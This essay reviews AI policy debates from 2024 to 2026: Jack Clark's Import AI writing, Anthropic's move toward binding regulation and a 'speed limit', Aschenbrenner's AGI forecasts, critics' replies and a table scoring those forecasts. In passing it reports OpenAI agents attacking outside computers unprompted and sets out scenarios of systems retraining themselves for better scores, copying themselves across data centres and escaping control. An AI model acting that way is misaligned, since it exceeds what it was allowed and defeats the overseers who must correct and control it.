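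Clark praised MIRI for being clear without adopting its position. He said he often expressed uncertainty about policy in public, partly in reaction to people who spoke overconfidently about things they had not thought hard about. He excluded MIRI from that group because its staff had studied the subject for decades and reached a coherent view, and he promised to write something equally blunt himself. This is hard to reconcile with his essay two weeks earlier, where he said that strong claims need strong evidence. A coherent view based on decades of study can still be wrong, and OpenAI's staff understood GPT-2 well in 2019 but misjudged when the harm would come.

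### The first replies

Willison called the essay fascinating and presented it as a cautionary note from an early supporter of regulating the training of large models. Another reader recommended reading all of it for its thoughts on policy.

Zvi Mowshowitz found the essay's account of GPT-2 insightful and said Clark's underlying view was not very different from his own. He too thought some proposals went too far, and he wanted governments to learn what AI systems could do. But he also wanted them to build the capacity to intervene later, and he distinguished sweeping plans from SB 1047, which he was trying to improve. He objected mainly that readers would take the essay as a warning against regulation. He said Anthropic had repeatedly given such warnings without explaining what was at stake or pushing for the rules it did want. Another critic suggested that people who had joined Anthropic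 for safety reasons should consider leaving, which Mowshowitz thought far too extreme.

A reader who commented on his post was harsher, pointing out that Anthropic had just joined TechNet, an industry group that opposed SB 1047, and saying that Anthropic's policy team seemed to have asked for almost nothing beyond voluntary promises and optional tests. The reader also recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Senate in 2023 that models should have to meet certain standards before deployment. If so, Clark was more cautious about regulation in 2024 than Amodei had been a year earlier.

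These critics had a point about how people would use the essay. That same week, an opponent of SB 1047 cited the old fears about GPT-2 as proof that governments should not restrict large training runs until harm had occurred. Clark had not gone that far, but his essay gave such opponents a useful example from someone who had worked at OpenAI when it released GPT-2.

### What Clark and Anthropic have said since

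Clark said that in 2025 he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" about AI, especially about how quickly powerful systems were arriving. He told Politico that systems matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in intellectual ability would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. In a short post on the interview, titled *Politico*, Willison wrote that he tends to ignore such statements from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but the newsletter made him take Clark more seriously. The forecast was a clear change from the 2024 essay, in which Clark had warned that people are unlikely to predict correctly when an ability will arrive.

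Clark also had better evidence of danger by then. In issue 410, published in April 2025, he covered a test of 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Clark thought the result was good reason to be nervous. It was the kind of measurement he had found missing from OpenAI's warnings in 2019, though it did not show that anyone could build a weapon with the model's help.

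The same issue contained an essay on what Clark called eschatological AI policy, meaning policy work by people who think AI could end the world. Clark asked readers to imagine a senior official already dealing with a war, inflation and terrorist plots when a young expert announces that something like a god will arrive in two years. The official can restrict exports, build up government expertise, negotiate voluntary commitments or pass laws. Each option uses up staff, money or political support, and angers someone. Even if the official does all of them, the expert will probably reply that this has only gained some time. Clark still thought that believers in catastrophe often fail to notice how they sound. But he wrote more about how hard it is to do enough than about the danger of doing too much, and he did not repeat the argument that governments never give powers back.

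Anthropic's position changed more sharply in June 2026. MIRI reported with approval that the company had said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted Amodei's call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", with testing and auditing comparable to those required for cars, aircraft and drugs. In an accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked that frontier developers be required to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators.

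In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI progress. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, researchers could learn a great deal from the models available. AI was also speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being told to.

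Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

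Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered these steps helpful but much too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he estimated that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, the 14-day wait by about two weeks, and the postponed training by two or three days, or at most slightly more. These estimates come from his group's model and are uncertain. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement to slow down.

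Amodei still rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Anthropic therefore still shares the doubt Clark expressed in 2024, although it now wants a pause to be possible. It also still favors measurement, but in a much more demanding form. Clark wanted governments to track what AI could do, whereas Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators.

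Anthropic has largely dropped the doubts about licences and powerful regulators. Amodei would let the government block a model's training, release or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable. A company would need to satisfy the government at each major step, even though the scheme would not be called a licence. The June framework's proposed thresholds exempt small developers, including those who publish open models, but a large company that gives its models away could face the same tests as Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both positions.

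Clark conceded in 2024 that continued scaling might require strict rules, which leaves room for this change. His worry about the ratchet is harder to satisfy. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would limit how officials use their powers but would not make them give any back. He would also let the responsible agency extend the 60-to-90-day wait substantially.

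## How near is AGI? Aschenbrenner's forecast and the opposing views

How urgently governments need to regulate AI depends partly on how soon AGI will arrive. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the boldest forecasts, writing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him that April.

### Why OpenAI fired him

Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and a second researcher for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* identified the second as Pavel Izmailov. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what OpenAI thought the two had leaked.

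On a June podcast quoted by NDTV, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He denied OpenAI's allegation that it contained sensitive information. He said a different document, his security memo, mattered more. He had received a formal warning after telling the board about weaknesses in OpenAI's security, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* quotes him as saying that the company named the memo as the reason it was firing him instead of just warning him again.

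Both sides agree that he shared a document with outsiders. The claim that OpenAI also punished him for informing the board, whose job was to oversee the company, rests on his own account of the memo.

### From GPT-4 to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner (2024) based his forecast in *Situational Awareness* on effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold on the same hardware. He measured its growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten.

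By his estimate, additional computing power contributed about half an OOM a year and better algorithms another half. Half an OOM is √10, or about 3.2, so together they multiplied effective compute by ten each year. Over four years:

4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 OOMs = 10,000

Aschenbrenner's own figure for the four years after GPT-4 was a factor of about 100,000, or five orders of magnitude (OOMs). His dates may explain most of the difference. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and his forecast ran to the end of 2027, nearly five years later. At one OOM a year, that gives a factor of about 56,000.

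He illustrated the effect of such an increase by comparing GPT-2 in 2019 to a preschooler and GPT-4 in 2023 to a smart high-school student. He thought another increase of the same size could produce models as capable as experts with doctorates. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes, such as giving a model tools, that let it use abilities it already has. He expected these changes to turn chatbots into agents that could do a remote worker's job.

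Aschenbrenner gave good examples of people underestimating AI. When researchers published the MATH problems in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of them. Professional forecasters expected modest progress, but the best models reached 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exam by 2029, but GPT-4 got an A two months later.

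Aschenbrenner also argued that once AGI existed, developers could run hundreds of millions of copies of it to do AI research. He thought these copies might make a decade of algorithmic progress, at least five orders of magnitude, in one year, which would lead to superintelligence by the end of the 2020s. He considered controlling such systems an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that a failure during such rapid change could be catastrophic.

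He also believed that superintelligence would give whichever country had it a decisive military advantage. He thought American labs protected their secrets so poorly that they were practically giving them to the Chinese Communist Party. He expected the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China.

### Doubts about the trends

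In August 2024, Trent Kannegieter replied in Lawfare, mainly disputing Aschenbrenner's timing. He thought the obstacles to AGI could be overcome, but that doing so would take new tools and more than three years. Developers might run out of high-quality public text around 2028, and copyright lawsuits could deprive them of some of the data they already had. Much expert knowledge, including knowledge of how to do research, has never been written down. Aschenbrenner had acknowledged the shortage of data but largely trusted the labs to find a way around it.

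Kannegieter also doubted that a system that sometimes invents facts could do research alone, because later work builds on earlier mistakes. A system that got each step right 99% of the time and never noticed an error would complete a hundred-step project without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A system that can test its own work, as is often possible with code, would do much better.

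He thought it was wrong to compare GPT-4 with a high-school student. It could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, but it got fewer than 10% of sums right once the numbers reached five digits. Mowshowitz, in *The Leopold model analysis and reactions*, also trusted the trend lines and the school comparison less than Aschenbrenner did, but thought the comparison might still give roughly the right answer.

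A model's equivalent school age depends on which ability one measures. GPT-4 beat most high-school students in exams but was far worse at carrying out a plan over weeks. This unevenness weakens Aschenbrenner's forecast less than it seems to, because AI could speed up AI research by being excellent at a few parts of it, such as writing code and checking experiments for bugs, without matching a teenager at everything else.

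Another reason the timetable mattered to Kannegieter was that leaders who believe a contest for world power will be decided in three years can justify almost anything, while an extra decade would leave time for safety research and diplomacy. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same forecast.

### What Import AI printed about AGI

Clark reported some of the sceptics' best evidence in issue 377. The ARC test, created by the researcher François Chollet in 2019, measures whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from very few examples. Each puzzle shows patterns of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new pattern. The best score had risen only from 20% in 2019 to 34% in June 2024, while models were improving quickly on other difficult tests. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder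 of the software company Zapier, offered $500,000 for any openly published system that scored above 85%, their rough estimate of human performance. Clark thought ARC complicated the idea that scaling up generative models would be enough to reach better-than-human general ability. According to Kannegieter, the record had already reached 43% by July.

In the essay Clark discussed in issue 375, Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argued that AGI would have to be a single machine that does everything, which he thought made no sense. Clark answered that companies with tens of billions of dollars were trying to build such a machine. Their efforts don't prove that it is possible. A better answer is that AGI need not do everything, since people have general intelligence and each of them is bad at many things.

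Mueller also argued that machines do not evolve or have goals of their own, and that people would notice a dangerous system and correct it. Clark agreed that machines did not yet evolve. But people were already retraining Facebook's open Llama models after release, and he could imagine a system retraining itself if someone told it to produce a version with a better test score. If AI systems improved themselves at machine speed, people might not be able to keep up.

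Finally, Mueller pointed out that an AGI would need weapons or other physical equipment, and energy to run them, before it could threaten humanity. Clark accepted this, but thought a system might copy itself into many data centres and devices and coordinate the copies. He cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that had caused physical damage. Clark showed that Mueller had not ruled out a dangerous AGI, but not that one was likely or near. He also criticised people who expect AGI for making confident, strange-sounding claims without explaining the technical steps that would lead to AGI.

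In July, in issue 378, Clark described research from the Chinese company Tencent and asked whether a slow takeoff, a gradual rise to superhuman AI, might feel like this at the beginning. The researchers had generated about a billion imaginary people and used 1.09 million of them to prompt GPT-4 to write varied mathematics problems. After training on these problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 64.9% on the MATH benchmark, ahead of a model ten times its size. The result was encouraging for anyone worried about a shortage of data, but it was weak evidence that AI could improve itself, because GPT-4o had written the solutions and the small model still scored below a version of GPT-4.

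The same issue had better evidence from Harvard and Princeton, where researchers trained models on chess games by players below a set rating. Some of the models then played better than any of those players. Different people make different mistakes, so a model that in effect takes a majority vote among the players can avoid many of their mistakes. The models surpassed the players only when the games were varied enough.

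In issue 380, weeks after warning about such forecasts, Clark made one that is easier to test. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and he predicted that an AI system would beat every human contestant by July 2026.

### Whether to race

Rob Bensinger of MIRI accepted much more of *Situational Awareness* than Kannegieter did. He thought superintelligence might be five to fifteen years away and agreed that it could kill everyone. But according to MIRI's summary of his reply, he argued that the United States should lead an alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence rather than race to build it.

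Bensinger's best argument is that a halt is more feasible than Aschenbrenner's plan. That plan requires researchers to make major discoveries about controlling AI within a few years, and a large government project to recognise the right ones while staying ahead of China. A halt requires governments to agree on a prohibition and enforce it, which they have done with other technologies. As a first step, Bensinger proposed confining frontier development to a small number of monitored computing centres, so that governments could stop it later. He also saw little sign that China's leaders wanted a race.

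Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would be unstable, because a country that broke it could quickly gain a decisive lead. That is a serious problem, but someone who thinks a superintelligence would probably escape control should still prefer the treaty, since building one first would not protect a country. There is more reason to worry about which country builds it first if one thinks the control problem will probably be solved.

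*Against Aschenbrenner* objected that his essays could help cause the race they describe, even if he is right about the technology. If officials learn about superintelligence mainly as a weapon that China might get first, they will turn to military measures, and cooperation will become harder.

### Trends since 2024

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing have done well. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) cites a June 2025 audit that found effective compute was growing at roughly the pace he predicted, with individual models up to half an OOM above or below his trend line. That margin is half a year of growth on his estimate, so the audit could not have detected a modest slowdown. Investment has grown faster than he expected. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $320 billion in 2025, much of it on AI.

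AI revenue has lagged behind Aschenbrenner's forecast of a $100 billion annual rate by mid-2026. In *How did Leopold do*, Harris (2026) had Claude check his forecasts against evidence available in March 2026, with Gemini criticising the results, and put the best figure at $60 billion. One reader replied that missing by less than a factor of two, with three months left, was not so bad. The two-year scorecard, also prepared with Claude's help, gave much lower figures for the AI labs that spring, with over $25 billion for OpenAI and about $20 billion for Anthropic.

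### Benchmarks and general ability

AI systems did well on ARC sooner than Clark and Kannegieter had reason to expect. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation, though it could not win the prize because OpenAI had not published it openly. Chollet's group then released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. *Perfect score achieved by an AI*, a discussion on a forecasting site, mentions that the best score on ARC-AGI-2 jumped from 54% to 84.6%.

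Results on SimpleBench, a common-sense test, support both sides. One question is how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. According to *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), strong high-school students score about 75%, while o1, a model newer than GPT-4, scored about half that. Aschenbrenner therefore overrated GPT-4, at least in common sense. But by March 2026 the best models had reached about human level, though developers may have tuned them for such tests.

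At the 2025 olympiad, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes the company as saying that its model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reported that 26 students scored higher. Neither system solved the sixth problem, nor did 569 of the 630 contestants. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* found the result uninformative because the five solved problems were all easier than the hardest one DeepMind had solved a year earlier. Clark's forecast was therefore unfulfilled after the 2025 contest, with one more contest before his deadline.

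Research mathematics is a better test, since nobody knows the answers in advance. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described the summer of 2025 as the tipping point, after which mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too unreliable began experimenting with them. In November 2026 a start-up called Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Clark wrote in *Import AI 480* that computers extending human knowledge was quickly becoming unremarkable. These proofs refute the claim that models can only repeat patterns from their training data, but they do not show that the same models can run a company or a laboratory, where nobody can check an answer as strictly as a proof.

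### AI that speeds up AI research

Aschenbrenner's forecast of superintelligence depends heavily on this point. In the summer of 2024, Clark reported METR tests in which the best public models managed about as many tasks as a person could do in 30 minutes. Progress since then has surprised even people who expected it. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how a January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked too conservative by early March.

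In mid-2026 the two-year scorecard still left the forecast of AGI by 2027 open, because no AI had been shown to carry out a whole research project on its own. METR published newer evidence that November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

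A doubling is a large change, and Kannegieter's argument gave little reason to expect it so soon. But it is far short of the tenfold acceleration Aschenbrenner described, and people still direct the work. Clark now expects both to change quickly. In a lecture summarised in daily.dev's *Import AI 458*, he predicted that by 2028 AI would be capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning it could build its own better successors.

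### The race with China

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have been his least reliable. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions, and noted that the United States had loosened export controls, whereas he had expected it to tighten security. By mid-2026 the US government had not started an AGI project, although his forecast runs to 2028.

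He also expected openly released models to fall behind as American labs kept their best algorithms secret. The two-year scorecard marks this as his one clear error, since DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models were only three to six months behind the best American ones. If rivals can catch up that quickly, secrecy gives a country a lead of only months, which weakens the case for racing. A commenter on the scorecard countered that the gap was still big enough to make a race urgent.

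None of this proves that Bensinger's alternative would work, and governments have not agreed to a halt.

### The forecasts so far

| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI computing grows very rapidly | Through 2027 | True so far, and faster than Aschenbrenner expected |
| Effective compute grows by about one OOM a year | Through 2027 | Roughly true up to June 2025 |
| Models outperform college graduates | 2025–26 | Largely true on tests of office work and programming |
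| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Behind schedule: $60 billion at best in March 2026 |
| Open models fall far behind | No fixed date | False so far |
| AI beats every contestant at the mathematical olympiad (Clark) | July 2026 | Not achieved in 2025; unconfirmed for 2026 |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| The US government runs an AGI project | 2027–28 | Not yet due |
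| AI capable of recursive self-improvement (Clark) | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | End of the decade | Not yet due |
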